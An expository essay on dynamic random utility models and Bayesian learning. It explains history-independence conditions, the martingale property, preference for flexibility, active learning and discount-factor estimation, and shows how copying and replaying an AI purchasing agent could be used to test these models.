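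Lotteries offer a way to test whether the extension is necessary. According to slides by Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, also titled *Dynamic Random Utility*, the basic model holds only if, among agents that chose the same lottery, the outcome each received makes no difference to later choices. Suppose a broker tosses a coin to decide whether to fill an order from X or Y. Agents that pick the broker have all made the same choice, so selection can't explain a difference between those sent to X and those sent to Y. If the two groups later choose differently from the same menu, the experience changed them.

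### Options that the agent turned down

If past choices matter only as evidence about utility, two histories that provide the same evidence must lead to the same later choices. Frick and colleagues derive two conditions from this idea, and both hold however utility changes.

**Contraction history independence** applies when adding options to a menu does not change the share of agents who choose an option p₀. It requires that agents who chose p₀ from the smaller menu and those who chose it from the larger one make later choices with the same probabilities.

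Frick and colleagues describe two shops whose customers have the same mix of preferences. Both shops sell non-organic milk (x) and organic milk (y). Shop B also sells a second organic brand (z), but only in the first week. The table uses the percentages from their slides.

| First choice | Shop A: share, then split between x and y a week later | Shop B: share, then split between x and y a week later |
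|---|---|---|
| x | 80%, then 90/10 | 80%, then 90/10 |
| y | 20%, then 60/40 | 15%, then 65/35 |
| z | not sold | 5%, then 45/55 |

Alice buys x at shop A and Barbara buys x at shop B. Barbara must prefer x to both organic brands, but Alice might prefer z to x, since she couldn't buy z. If any customers bought x only because z was unavailable, x would have a smaller share at shop B than at shop A, but its share is 80% at both. So the two purchases are evidence of the same preferences, and x's customers must split 90/10 in the second week at both shops.

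Shop B's y and z customers together are the same kind of people as shop A's y customers, so their average has to match shop A's 60%. It does, because three-quarters of 65% plus a quarter of 45% is 60%. Shop B's y customers alone do not have to match, because some of those who would have bought y moved to z.

Real shares are rarely identical, but Frick and colleagues show that nearly equal shares must lead to nearly equal later choices. If z had reduced x's share from 80% to 78%, 2.5% of shop A's x customers would have bought z at shop B, so the later choices of the two shops' x customers could differ by at most 2.5 percentage points.

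The condition rules out the mere-exposure effect, in which seeing an option without choosing it changes later choices. Barbara's second purchase can't depend on whether she noticed z on the shelf.

A language model could violate this. If the purchasing agent turns down a bid from supplier Z, the bid may stay in its context window, and the extra text could affect next week's choice between X and Y. The violation could be rational, because even a rejected bid can contain information about X. In Frick and colleagues' model, the menus an agent sees can't change its utility, so neither effect is possible. A failed test would therefore show that the rejected bid affected the choice, but the researcher would need other menus to find out why.

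### School places and lotteries

The second condition deals with a gap in the data. When a choice determines the next menu, nobody observes what the agent would have chosen from a different menu.

In the example given by Frick and colleagues, parents choose between two schools and then arrange after-school care. School 2 leaves them with home care or an expensive private centre. School 1 also runs a cheaper programme of its own. The slides give these percentages:

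| | Home care | Private centre | School programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| School 1 parents | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| School 2 parents | 80% | 20% | not offered |

The private centre is more popular at school 1, even though parents there have an extra option. No random utility model could produce this from a single population. The figures are consistent with dynamic random utility because different parents chose each school. For example, parents who find home care difficult may have preferred school 1 for its programme. An observer who ignored the first choice would wrongly conclude that no random utility model fits.

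We can use a lottery for places to learn what school 1 parents would do without the school programme. Suppose each applicant to school 1 gets in with probability λ and otherwise goes to school 2. A parent who maximises expected utility values an application at λU(1) + (1 − λ)U(2), where U(1) and U(2) are the values of the two schools. This exceeds U(2) exactly when U(1) does, so the same parents apply whether the chance of admission is 10% or 90%. Those who lose the lottery have school 1 preferences and a school 2 menu, the combination that was missing.

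**Linear history independence** generalizes this. It requires that choosing p₀ from a menu lead to the same later choices as choosing "p₀ with probability λ, otherwise q" from a menu in which every option has been mixed with q in the same way, whatever the value of λ. If q itself comes from a menu, the condition applies to the average over everything the agent might have picked from that menu.

The condition rules out later behaviour that depends on the odds. It would fail if long odds attracted a different kind of applicant, or if parents reacted differently to losing a 90% chance than to losing a 10% chance. A researcher can test it by varying λ. But it relies on expected utility, so it assumes more about the agent than contraction history independence does.

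### From choices back to utilities

Frick and colleagues prove that some utility process can account for a full set of choice frequencies if and only if the frequencies meet four requirements. The first two are the history conditions. The third is that choices after each history satisfy the usual rules for random expected utility, and the fourth is that small changes in a history do not cause unexplained jumps in later choices.

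The shorter direction of the proof assumes that a utility process generates the choices. Histories that correspond to the same set of possible utilities must then be followed by the same choice probabilities. The other direction starts with the choice frequencies and constructs a utility process that generates them. An example with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose three tastes can explain the agents' first choices. In half of the runs, the agent chooses mainly on price, in 30% mainly on punctuality, and in 20% on both.

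First, the researcher constructs a menu D with three options, each the favourite of exactly one taste, so a run's choice from D identifies its taste. The researcher then offers X and Y in the next period. Suppose 90% of the runs that cared about price choose X, compared with 10% of those that cared about punctuality and 40% of those that cared about both.

Next, the researcher wants to predict what happens after a run has picked X over Y in the first period. Suppose only the runs that care about price or about both would pick X. They make up 70% of the total, so the share of them that picks X again should be

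(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4) / 0.7 = 76%

This calculation assumes that a price-minded run behaves the same later whether it first chose from D or from {X, Y}. The two history conditions justify this assumption because they require the same later choices after any two histories that identify the same taste.

They also justify the averaging. If each lottery on a menu gives a 50% chance of an option from {X, Y} and a 50% chance of an option from D, an agent that maximises expected utility picks its favourite for each half. Its choice therefore shows both that it prefers X to Y and which of the three tastes it has. Under linear history independence, averaging over the D half recovers the choices that follow a simple choice of X over Y. The result is the weighted average above.

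With enough data, this procedure uniquely determines from the frequencies how likely each ranking of lotteries is and how likely each is to follow another. It does not determine whether utility differences grew from one period to the next or why a ranking changed. A narrower model in which the agent gradually learns about a fixed taste needs further conditions.

Dynamic random utility can't exactly describe some choices by current AI models, even in the first period. The theorem requires a random utility model to fit the first period on its own, and Chang and colleagues found that no random utility model could reproduce the choices of GPT-6 Luna or DeepSeek V4 Flash among Apple Watches. Dynamic random utility might still be a useful approximation if the discrepancies come mainly from position bias.

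### An agent that can be copied, reset and replayed

Frick and colleagues interpret their probabilities as the behaviour of a large population in which each agent goes through the decisions once, but they note that the results also allow for one agent that goes through them repeatedly. An AI agent can do this because a researcher can reset it to a saved state before each attempt.

Copying a system also helps locate the source of a lasting preference. Sampling noise doesn't carry over from one order to the next, so if one copy keeps favouring X and another keeps favouring Y, the difference must lie in their context windows, stored notes or weights.

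For example, 1,000 identical copies might write themselves a note before placing any orders. By chance, half write "keep costs down" and half write "avoid delays". The first group mostly buys from X and the second from Y, and they do so again the next week. This is selection, since the notes explain the purchases in both weeks. The researcher can read these notes, whereas Heckman had to estimate the unobserved differences between his subjects.

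Replay lets a researcher make the comparison with an "otherwise identical individual" that Heckman needed. The researcher saves one run just before its first order and makes two sets of copies, identical except that one set gets a record of an order from X and the other a record of an order from Y. All the copies then choose from the same menu. Any difference between the two sets' choices beyond sampling noise is an effect of the recorded order. The researcher would need about 400 copies in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point gap in the earlier table.

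The recorded order may lead the agent to continue a pattern in its input, or to infer that the company likes X. If the record includes a delivery report, the agent also learns something about the supplier. All of these are causal effects, and a deployed agent that reads its own log is exposed to them. The researcher can partly separate them by leaving out the delivery report or by telling the agent that the supplier was chosen by coin flip.

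The agent may also notice that an assigned history contradicts its reasoning. If the context window contains its reasoning in favour of Y, followed by an order from X, it may treat the order as a mistake and correct it. Deleting the reasoning avoids the contradiction but removes something that might have influenced the next choice. It is cleaner to branch the run before the agent starts reasoning about the order.

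Resetting makes the school lottery less important, because a researcher can take a copy that chose school 1 and offer it only home care or the private centre. But the copy may have expected the school programme, and its surprise could affect the choice. With a lottery, the agent knows in advance that it might face either menu.

### When the estimate of a taste changes the taste

In dynamic random utility, an observer gradually estimates an agent's tastes from its choices, and this estimate has no influence on the agent. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (Pramanik, August 2026) proposes a rival model in which the observer's estimate influences the agent.

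The estimate is a probability distribution over the agent's possible tastes, given everything observed so far. In Pramanik's model, this distribution can affect the agent's present utility, how its tastes change, or both. Tastes influence what people observe, the observations change the estimate, and the estimate changes tastes. Pramanik's example is a market in which investors choose between a safe and a risky asset. They watch overall trading levels, infer how others feel about risk, and become more or less willing to take risks themselves.

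Pramanik's paper is purely theoretical and does not discuss AI, but a deployed agent could easily be part of such a loop. The memory systems that review past sessions might record that the agent prefers Y, and the agent would then read that note before placing its next order.

Suppose X's lead over Y, in points of utility, is spread evenly across runs from −2 to 2, so half of the runs favour each supplier. The ordering software displays an estimate of the share of runs that favour Y. Each percentage point above 50 lowers X's lead by 0.02 points, and each one below 50 raises it by the same amount. If the display shows 70%, X loses 0.4 points and wins 40% of the orders. If it shows 30%, X wins 60%, even though the runs' underlying preferences are the same in both cases.

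Pramanik proves that a model like this is equivalent to dynamic random utility only if, for an agent with a given taste, changing the estimate never changes its ranking of the options or the probabilities of its later tastes. Exceptions with zero probability don't count. If changing the estimate does change either one, and the menus are varied enough for this to be detectable, no dynamic random utility model can produce the full set of choice probabilities.

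That set includes cases that would never arise on their own. In Pramanik's model the estimate is always correct given the evidence, so someone who only watched the runs in this example would see a display of 50% and half of the orders going to X. The 40% and 60% figures come from showing the runs an estimate that is wrong about them. If the evidence behind the estimate doesn't depend on the agents' menus or choices, we can treat the utilities that the feedback produces as another random process, and dynamic random utility will fit what happens. The impossibility result is therefore of limited use to someone who has only an order book.

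Someone who can copy the agent can test whether an estimate influences its choices. They can start the copies from one saved run, show some an estimate of 70% and others 30%, and keep the orders, deliveries and other notes the same. If the two groups choose differently, the estimate has influenced them.

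## What would gradual learning about a fixed taste look like?

Dynamic random utility lets an agent's utility change for almost any reason. Gradual learning is the special case in which the agent has a fixed taste but doesn't fully know it. A diner who has never eaten oysters is in this position. So is a purchasing agent that doesn't yet know how much supplier X's service is worth to the company, or how much the company minds paying extra.

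Frick and colleagues call this case Bayesian evolving beliefs and write it as

u(t) = E[ ũ | F(t) ]

Here ũ is the fixed taste, F(t) is everything the agent knows in period t, and u(t) is the utility it acts on in that period. The agent forgets nothing, so F(t) can only grow. The agent always acts on its best current estimate of the fixed taste.

Evidence that an agent is learning in this way has to come from how choices in one period relate to choices in the next. Within a single period, any mix of estimates looks the same as a mix of tastes.

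### Why today's estimate equals the average of tomorrow's

Suppose an order from X is worth either 2 points more than an order from Y or 1 point less, with equal chance. If we set Y's value at 0, X's expected value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, so the agent buys from X. It then receives a delivery report that is right 80% of the time.

- After a good report, the chance that X is the better supplier rises to 80%, and X's expected value rises to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4.
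- After a bad report, the chance falls to 20% and X's expected value falls to −0.4, so the agent switches to Y.

The two reports are equally likely, so the two possible estimates average 0.5, the agent's starting estimate. This is the martingale property, meaning that the expected value of tomorrow's belief equals today's belief.

The property doesn't depend on these numbers. An agent that expected its estimate to rise would already have a reason to raise it. To prove the property in general, let p be the agent's probability that X is better. After a report r, Bayes' rule changes it to p × P(r if X is better) / P(r). To average over the possible reports, we multiply each new probability by P(r) and add the results. The P(r) terms cancel, which leaves p multiplied by the sum of P(r if X is better) over all reports. That sum is 1, so the average is p. X's expected value is a linear function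 of p, so its average stays the same too.

The same holds at every later step. After one good report, the probability of a second is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. A second good report would raise the estimate to about 1.82, and a bad one would cancel the first and return the estimate to 0.5. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 1.4, the same as the estimate after one good report.

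The estimates have this property, but the purchases don't. If we ran the agent many times, with a good X in half the runs and a bad X in the other half, every run would buy from X at first. After one report, 50% would. After two reports, 66% would, because the runs with a bad report followed by a good one would go back to X.

Gradual learning can also produce a steady trend. If a company's 1,000 copies all deal with the same X, and X is the better supplier, 80% of them get a good first report and their average estimate rises from 0.5 to 1.04. The average stays at 0.5 only when it is taken over good and bad suppliers in the proportions the agent expects. An observer who sees one company's agents drift towards X therefore can't conclude that they break the martingale property. To test that, a researcher needs to vary whether X is the better supplier as well as the reports the agents get, which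 is possible in experiments on language models.

### Contracts that a gradual learner never signs

Suppose the agent has to commit today to a supplier for each of the next two months. The value of a contract is this month's utility plus δ times the utility it expects next month, where δ is the discount factor, the weight on later utility. By the martingale property, the utility that the agent expects from X next month is its estimate of X now. Before any report arrives, the four contracts are worth:

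| This month, then next month | Value |
|---|---|
| X, then X | 0.5 + 0.5δ |
| X, then Y | 0.5 |
| Y, then X | 0.5δ |
| Y, then Y | 0 |

The agent chooses "X, then X" for any positive δ. If the estimate of X were negative, it would choose "Y, then Y". A gradual learner never commits to a mixed contract when both constant contracts are available, unless it is exactly indifferent. Frick and colleagues call this a stationary consumption preference and prove that it distinguishes gradual learning from all other kinds of change. The proof assumes that the agent correctly foresees how its utility might evolve, and that it always ranks one pair of outcomes the same way, such as more money over less.

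An agent whose taste really changes can fail this test. For example, a run might value supplier X at 1, supplier Y at 0 and supplier Z at 0.9, with a 20% chance that its values for X and Y swap next month while its value for Z stays the same. The run prefers X to Z today but expects X to be worth only 0.8 next month, so it signs a contract for X this month and Z next month. A gradual learner with the same present values would expect X to be worth 1 next month, on average, and would sign for X in both months.

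A rational agent can fail the test. For example, if the company has announced a budget cut for next month, the agent should commit to the better supplier now and the cheaper one later.

A language model that samples its answers gives every contract some probability, so requiring that it never sign a mixed contract is too strict. If the agent chooses among the four contracts in the table by the logit formula, with a noise scale of 1 and no discounting, it signs "X, then X" 39% of the time and each mixed contract 24% of the time. A tester should therefore check whether the agent signs a mixed contract more often than either constant one.

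### Inertia and persistence

Gradual learning also produces a pattern in repeated purchases when the agent has made no prior commitment. Suppose it bought from X last month when Y was also available, and it now has to choose between just those two. There must be some chance that it buys from X again, a property Frick and colleagues call consumption inertia. X's estimated lead over Y was positive last month, so this month's possible leads average to a positive number and can't all be negative.

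A high rate of switching is compatible with learning about a fixed taste, because an agent may try an option that has only a small chance of being better. Suppose a new supplier has a 10% chance of being worth 20 points more than Y and a 90% chance of being worth 1 point less. Its expected lead is 1.1 points, so the agent tries it. If a report then shows which is the case, the agent goes back to Y in nine runs out of ten.

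The later menu has to contain only the two options, because the agent may stop choosing a compromise once it knows more. Suppose X is worth 0, and one of Y and Z is worth 1 while the other is worth −2, with equal chance of either being the good one. Y and Z each have an expected value of −0.5, so the agent picks X. Once it learns which one is worth 1, it always picks that one from all three. If it has to choose between X and Y alone, it still picks X when Y is worth −2, which is half the time.

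A population of gradual learners can, however, violate consumption persistence, which characterizes tastes that change but tend to last. Consumption persistence requires that runs that bought from X be at least as likely as other runs to buy from X later, if the menu has no new options. None of the runs that chose X as a compromise will choose it from the full menu after learning the truth. Other runs may have bought from Y because they thought it had a 70% chance of being worth 1 and a 30% chance of being worth −1. When they learn the truth, 30% of them switch to X, so last month's Y customers become more likely to buy from X than last month's X customers are.

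Tastes that really change but tend to last can violate persistence too. Frick and colleagues give an example with three tastes, which we can apply to three suppliers. X is the cheapest, Z is the most punctual, and Y is in between. The table shows how likely each taste is to follow each of the others.

| Taste this month | Price next month | Balance next month | Punctuality next month |
|---|---|---|---|
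| Price (buys X) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Balance (buys Y) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Punctuality (buys Z) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Runs that already had a given taste are the most likely to have it next month. But suppose Z is unavailable next month, so runs that care about punctuality buy from Y instead. Then two-thirds of the runs that bought from Y this month buy from Y again, a smaller share than the three-quarters of Z's customers who switch to Y.

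Under a sticky process, a run that abandons its taste draws a new one independently of the old one, so former customers of Y and Z would be equally likely to buy from Y. An agent that slowly comes to care more about price is unlikely to behave this way.

Repeat purchases do little to distinguish the two explanations, because an agent with a sticky taste often keeps that taste and so also shows inertia. The long contracts are a better test because they reveal what the agent expects its own valuations to be.

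### What a wish for more options reveals

Now suppose the agent can order from X this month and wait for the delivery report before choosing next month's supplier. It will buy from X, worth 1.4, if the report is good, and from Y, worth 0, if it is bad. Leaving the choice open is worth 0.7 on average, while committing to X is worth 0.5. An agent that expected to learn nothing would value the two options equally.

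The economist David Kreps developed this idea in 1979 by studying preferences between menus, where the agent picks a menu now and an option from it later. An agent that expects to learn never minds having more options, and it strictly prefers a larger menu if it might want the extra ones. Its choice of menu therefore reveals something about what it expects to learn.

This evidence can be ambiguous. *Learning the Krepsian State* (Piermont, Takeoka and Teper, 2016) gives the example of an agent that ranks menus drawn from three options only by how many options they contain. The agent might think its true ranking is one of X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, or one of X-Z-Y, Y-X-Z and Z-Y-X. Both sets of possibilities produce the same choices between simple menus.

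They separate the two by offering menus of sequences. Suppose that every sequence gives X or Y in the first month, X or Z in the second, and Y or Z in the third. Each ranking then has one best sequence, which for X-Z-Y is "X, X, Z". If a menu already holds the best sequences for the first set of rankings, adding "X, X, Z" is valuable only to an agent that thinks X-Z-Y is possible. The method relies on the taste staying fixed, so that pairwise choices in three different months can determine one ranking.

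*A Theory of Subjective Learning* (Dillenberger, Lleras and colleagues, 2014) applies the idea to beliefs about the world. In its example there are two possible states. One bet pays 1 in the first state, another pays 1 in the second, and a safe option pays 3/4 in both. Someone prefers the safe option to either bet alone. If she sees no benefit in adding the bets to the safe option, she expects no information strong enough to make her bet. If she wouldn't mind losing the safe option from a menu of all three, she is sure she will get such information. If she values having both the bets and the safe option on the menu, she thinks it might come.

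With enough comparisons of this kind, her choices between menus determine exactly one probability distribution over the beliefs she might hold later. Dillenberger and colleagues also prove that one person has a stronger preference for flexibility than another precisely when she expects to be better informed. A stronger preference means that she prefers a menu to a fixed option whenever the other person does. Being better informed means that her possible future beliefs are more spread out around the same average. The average has to be the same because, by the martingale property, it equals her current belief.

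One application is insider trading. A company offers an employee shares that she can't sell until after a public announcement, or shares that she can sell earlier at the market price. If she will know only what the market knows, the right to sell early is worth nothing to her. If she insists on it, she may be expecting private information. (She may also want to be able to react to surprise public news, so a regulator would have to allow for the ordinary market value of that right.)

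Adding deadlines to menus reveals when someone expects to learn. Dillenberger and colleagues consider dated menus, each a set of options with a deadline for choosing one. They also assume that a later deadline is never worse and that the deadline doesn't matter if the menu has only one option. Choices between dated menus then determine the expected spread of beliefs at every date.

Suppose the purchasing agent expects one report by Wednesday and a second by Friday, and the choice between X and Y is worth 0.5 if it has to decide on Monday, 0.7 on Wednesday and 0.78 on Friday. Perfect information would raise the value to 1.

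One menu isn't enough to establish this. A report that is right only 60% of the time would move the estimate of X from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2. The agent would buy from X in either case, so it would pay nothing to wait for the report, even though it expected to learn from it. If X charged an extra 0.5 points, the agent would buy from X only after a favorable report, and waiting would be worth 0.15.

The assumption about single options can also fail. If ordering on Friday means the part arrives later, the agent has a reason to order on Monday even when X is the only supplier. To avoid this, the experimenter would have to change the decision date while keeping the delivery date the same.

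Sampling noise is another complication. Frick and colleagues show that in a standard econometric model, which adds fresh noise to the value of every action, an agent sometimes chooses a smaller menu over a larger one, though less than half the time. A language model that samples between the answers "decide now" and "decide later" would do the same, so occasionally choosing "decide now" doesn't show that it expects to learn nothing.

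### Comparing the agent's beliefs with the world

An agent's menu choices reveal what it expects to learn, which may differ from what it does learn. We can test its expectations by checking whether it uses the options it keeps open. In the models of Frick and colleagues, an agent that correctly predicts its future utility values an extra option exactly when there is some chance it will choose that option. A purchasing agent that pays to keep Y available but never buys from Y in any run has therefore misjudged its own future choices.

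A more direct check requires knowing what happened in the world. In *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, Duraj (2018) assumes that the observer records the menu, the choice and the outcome in each period. If the agent's beliefs are correct given its private information, each outcome must follow a choice as often as the beliefs behind that choice imply.

In the original figures for the purchasing agent, an order from X was worth 10 points if it came on time and nothing if it came late, and an order from Y was worth 7.5. The agent should therefore buy from X only when it thinks X has at least a 75% chance of being on time. If only 60% of its orders from X arrive on time over a long period, its beliefs must be wrong. Changing Y's price changes the 75% threshold, so offering Y at different prices gives a more precise picture of what the agent believes.

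The purchasing agent doesn't fit this design in one respect. Duraj requires the observer to see the outcome whatever the agent chooses, but when the agent buys from Y, nobody sees how punctual X would have been that week.

Observed outcomes can also help separate biased beliefs from tastes. Duraj gives the example of an employer who hires applicants from one group more often than from another, although both groups do the job equally well. The employer may underestimate the second group or get less satisfaction from its success, and either could produce the same gap in hiring. Menus of guaranteed outcomes can distinguish the two explanations, because beliefs about performance are irrelevant when the outcome is guaranteed.

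When taste is fixed and known, Duraj measures bias as the weight a belief puts on a chosen extreme rather than on the truth. If the true success rate is 50% and the extreme is 0%, an employer who believes the rate is 35% has a bias of 0.3.

An agent with wrong beliefs can still satisfy the martingale property under those beliefs. Suppose the purchasing agent expects half of its reports to be good, but 70% are. After one report, its average estimate of X is 0.7 × 1.4 + 0.3 × (−0.4) = 0.86, up from 0.5. An outsider who knows the true frequency can predict this rise, but the agent can't. Duraj allows such errors, as long as the agent follows Bayes' rule given its own beliefs and never encounters an outcome it had ruled out. The model doesn't cover an agent whose updating doesn't follow Bayes' rule from any starting belief.

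The framework can also show when learning about taste ends. In another of Duraj's examples, a student is unsure which career she wants. Until her taste settles, she may want to keep open an internship that currently looks worse than another whatever her grades turn out to be, because she may come to like the field. Once her taste has settled, such an internship adds nothing to her menu, even if she still doesn't know her grades. A student who reaches this point earlier has learned her taste faster.

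### When the agent has to try an option to learn about it

In the cases so far, the agent received information regardless of what it chose. An agent that learns by trying options has to decide what to find out. Economists call this active learning.

Suppose that X is now worth either 2 points more than Y or 3 points less, with equal chance, and that one order reveals which. X's expected value is −0.5. The agent will place two orders. Ignoring discounting, their total value is:

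| First order | Second order | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Y | has to be Y | 0 |
| X | has to be Y | −0.5 |
| Y | free choice | 0 |
| X | free choice | −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |

The agent buys from Y first if its second order has to go to Y, but from X first if it can choose freely the second time. Its estimate of X is the same in both cases, but it can use what it learns about X only when the second choice is free.

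*Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017) studies this kind of reversal. In its example, Alice knows how much she likes the bus but has never used Uber, and expects to like it less. She takes the bus to work on what she thinks is her last day of commuting. During the day she learns that she will be commuting for a few more weeks, and she takes an Uber home. An observer who inferred her tastes from each trip would conclude that they had reversed, but she took the Uber only to find out how much she likes it, which is useful now that she has more trips to make.

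So under active learning, an observer can't infer the agent's current estimate directly from its current choice. Several of the other signatures still appear, at least in part.

The martingale property holds for any source of information, including one the agent picks. If the agent tries X, its estimate moves to 2 or −3, which average −0.5. If it buys from Y, its estimate stays at −0.5.

**Stationarity** still holds for binding contracts. Information is useless to an agent that has no later choice to make, so each contract is still worth the sum of the agent's present estimates. In Cooke's model, the agent's ranking of commitments to a single later option doesn't depend on what it consumes first. With the numbers above, "Y, then Y" is worth 0, the two mixed contracts are worth −0.5 each, and "X, then X" is worth −1.

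**Inertia** holds when the agent tries an option to learn about that option. For example, half of the runs that try X keep buying from it. Inertia can fail when the agent buys one thing to learn about another. Suppose a trial box is worth 0.1 points less than an order from Y, but reveals how good X is. If next month's menu will probably be X or Y, the agent buys the box. If that menu turns out to be the box or Y instead, the agent always takes Y, because it has nothing more to learn from the box. Cooke gives the similar example of a sampler platter, which may be a poor meal but lets the diner learn about several dishes.

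**The preference for flexibility** also remains, but it depends on what the agent does in the meantime. Alice gains from being able to choose between the bus and Uber tomorrow if she takes an Uber today, but not if she takes the bus. Taking a Lyft today may also make the choice valuable, if she thinks her tastes for Lyft and Uber are related. In the model of Piermont and colleagues, waiting has no value unless the agent tries something new before the deadline. A researcher who used dated menus to find out when an agent expects to learn would therefore have to know what it planned to try.

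Piermont and colleagues also propose a way to test whether an agent learns only from its own experience. They imagine someone choosing between two laptops and two phones, who thinks that three combinations of tastes are possible:

- She prefers the Mac and the iPhone.
- She prefers the Mac and the Android phone.
- She prefers the PC and the Android phone.

By trying both laptops, she learns which one she prefers, and she learns about phones only what that preference implies. She loses nothing by deciding in advance to take one phone if she prefers the Mac and the other if she prefers the PC. If she insists on leaving the choice of phone open even after she knows which laptop she prefers, she must expect information from somewhere else.

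The same test could be useful for an agent whose memory other sessions or people can edit. If the agent wants to keep options open even when its own trials couldn't help it choose between them, it expects to get information from elsewhere. However, Piermont and colleagues assume that one trial of each option settles how they compare, and that repeating a trial teaches nothing. This assumption doesn't hold when an agent is judging a supplier's punctuality, for example, because one delivery isn't enough to establish it.

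When evidence is noisy, active learning can also stop too soon. The earlier agent valued X at 0.5 until a bad report lowered its estimate to −0.4. If it considers only the next order, it buys from Y. It then receives no more reports about X, so its estimate never changes and it keeps buying from Y indefinitely. X is actually the better supplier in one in five such cases. The agent's order book would look the same as that of an agent that knew for certain that Y was better.

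## How does discounting enter the models, and can it be measured?

An agent that can sign a contract, wait for a report or try an unfamiliar supplier has to weigh later results against present ones, and the discount factor δ sets that weight. (Evidence discounting is a separate matter, in which a learner gives some observations less weight than Bayes' rule would.)

### The Bellman equation

Frick and colleagues describe a forward-looking agent with evolving utility by the equation

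U(t)[z, A] = u(t)[z] + δ(t) × E[ max U(t+1)[p] | F(t) ]

where the maximum is over every option p in menu A. The agent is valuing a choice that gives it outcome z now and menu A next period.

- u(t)[z] is the utility of the present outcome, such as this month's delivery.
- max U(t+1)[p] is the value of the best option on the next menu, according to the utility the agent will have by then.
- E[ … | F(t) ] averages that value over everything that might happen, given what the agent knows now.
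- δ(t) is the discount factor, which may itself change over time.

Economists call this a Bellman equation. U(t+1) has the same form as U(t), so it includes the value of the menu after next, and so on. In the last period only u is left, so one can solve the equation by working backwards from there.

The maximum is inside the average because the agent learns before it chooses. In the earlier example, Y is worth 0 and a delivery report will move X's value from 0.5 to either 1.4 or −0.4, so a free choice next month is worth 0.7 on average, compared with 0.5 for a commitment to X. If the agent buys from X now, its total is 0.5 + 0.7δ if it stays free to switch and 0.5 + 0.5δ if it commits. Flexibility is worth the difference, 0.2δ, so an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would give up as much as 0.18 points to keep it.

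The equation also requires the agent to value the present and the future separately. Suppose one lottery offers even odds of a good delivery with a wide menu next month or a bad delivery with a narrow menu next month. A second lottery swaps the menus. The agent must value the two lotteries equally, because both offer the same chance of a good delivery and the same chance of a wide menu.

### Why choices may not reveal the discount factor

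If utilities can evolve freely, an observer can't work out δ from how much an agent values flexibility, because multiplying all future utility by some number and dividing δ by the same number changes no choice. Suppose a second agent has a discount factor of only 0.45, but its company's busy season starts next month, so every gain and loss will count double. X will be worth 2.8 or −0.8 to it, and flexibility is worth 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18, the same as for the first agent. Next month's choices can't distinguish the two agents either, since doubling every utility leaves the ranking unchanged.

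Gradual learning rules out this rescaling. The possible values of X next month must average to its present value, 0.5, by the martingale property. The second agent's possible values average 1.0, so it can't be learning about a fixed taste. Frick and colleagues prove that under gradual learning only one discount factor fits the choices. Other assumptions can also fix the scale, for instance that the agent values money separately from everything else and always to the same degree.

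For a gradual learner, a lottery would measure δ directly. The researcher offers a choice between getting X next month for certain and getting X this month with probability q, with Y filling every other order. The first option is worth 0.5δ and the second 0.5q, so the agent is indifferent when q equals δ. The busy-season agent would also be indifferent at q = 0.9, so a researcher who wrongly assumed that its taste was fixed would report a discount factor of 0.9, twice the true value.

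### Noise in outcomes and noise in actions

An estimate of δ also depends on how the observer models the noise in the agent's choices. Frick and colleagues contrast two kinds of noise. **Shocks to consumption** change what an outcome is worth, as when a breakdown makes a punctual delivery more valuable that week. **Shocks to actions** change the value of every action, including waiting, even if waiting delivers nothing. The standard dynamic logit model, which economists often use to estimate preferences from sequences of choices, uses shocks to actions, adding fresh Gumbel noise to the value of every action in every period.

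This leads the dynamic logit model to predict odd behaviour. In an example from Frick and colleagues, a student with offers from two PhD programmes can choose before or after the visit days, which she will attend in any case. Deciding early gains her nothing, since the programme starts on the same date either way. If the shocks are to consumption, she always waits unless she is exactly indifferent. In the dynamic logit model, she decides early more than half the time.

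To see why, suppose the programmes are equally good, δ is 0.9 and the noise has a scale of 1. Each draw of noise averages zero, but she picks the programme with the higher draw, and the higher of two draws averages ln 2, or 0.693. This counts as a real gain in the model. It is worth 0.9 × 0.693 = 0.624 today if she decides one period from now, and 0.81 × 0.693 = 0.561 if she decides two periods from now. The difference is 0.062, and because her present choice is also noisy, she decides early with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.062)), or 51.6%.

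This effect is small, though it would rise to 55% with ten equally good programmes. The response to uncertainty is harder to defend, because when the programmes differ in value, more noise makes the student more likely to decide early. Greater uncertainty about her utilities should make her more inclined to wait.

The same assumption distorts estimates of δ. Suppose the purchasing agent can order part A now, or wait a month and then choose between A and a new part, B. A is worth 1 point on average and B is worth 0, and each value varies from month to month with standard normal noise. The value of waiting has no noise, but an observer fits a model that wrongly adds the same noise to it.

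| True discount factor | Share that order now | Estimated discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 61% | 0.50 |

The extra noise pushes the model's predictions towards an even split, so fitting the data requires a more extreme discount factor. Frick and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the noise is symmetric with a single peak. The estimate of δ is too high if most agents wait and too low if most don't. The estimated difference in value between A and B is still correct, because it comes from the choices made after waiting.

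### Does a language model anticipate its own noise?

A language model that samples its answers acts noisily, like the dynamic logit agent. But the dynamic logit agent also expects its future noise and counts it as a benefit, and softmax sampling does not imply that a language model does the same.

Suppose X will be worth 1 next month and Y will be worth 0. With a noise scale of 1, the agent will pick X 73% of the time if both are available. It now chooses, with the same amount of noise, between a menu that contains only X, worth 1, and a menu that contains both. Ignoring discounting, its choice depends on how it treats its future noise:

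| Treatment of future noise | Value of the menu with both | How often it picks that menu |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1.00 | 50% |
| Expects it to cause mistakes | 0.73 | 43% |
| Counts it as utility, as in dynamic logit | 1.31 | 58% |

In the middle row, an agent that expects to make mistakes may want bad options removed. This is the idea behind a 2018 model by the economist Shaowei Ke, which Frick and colleagues discuss.

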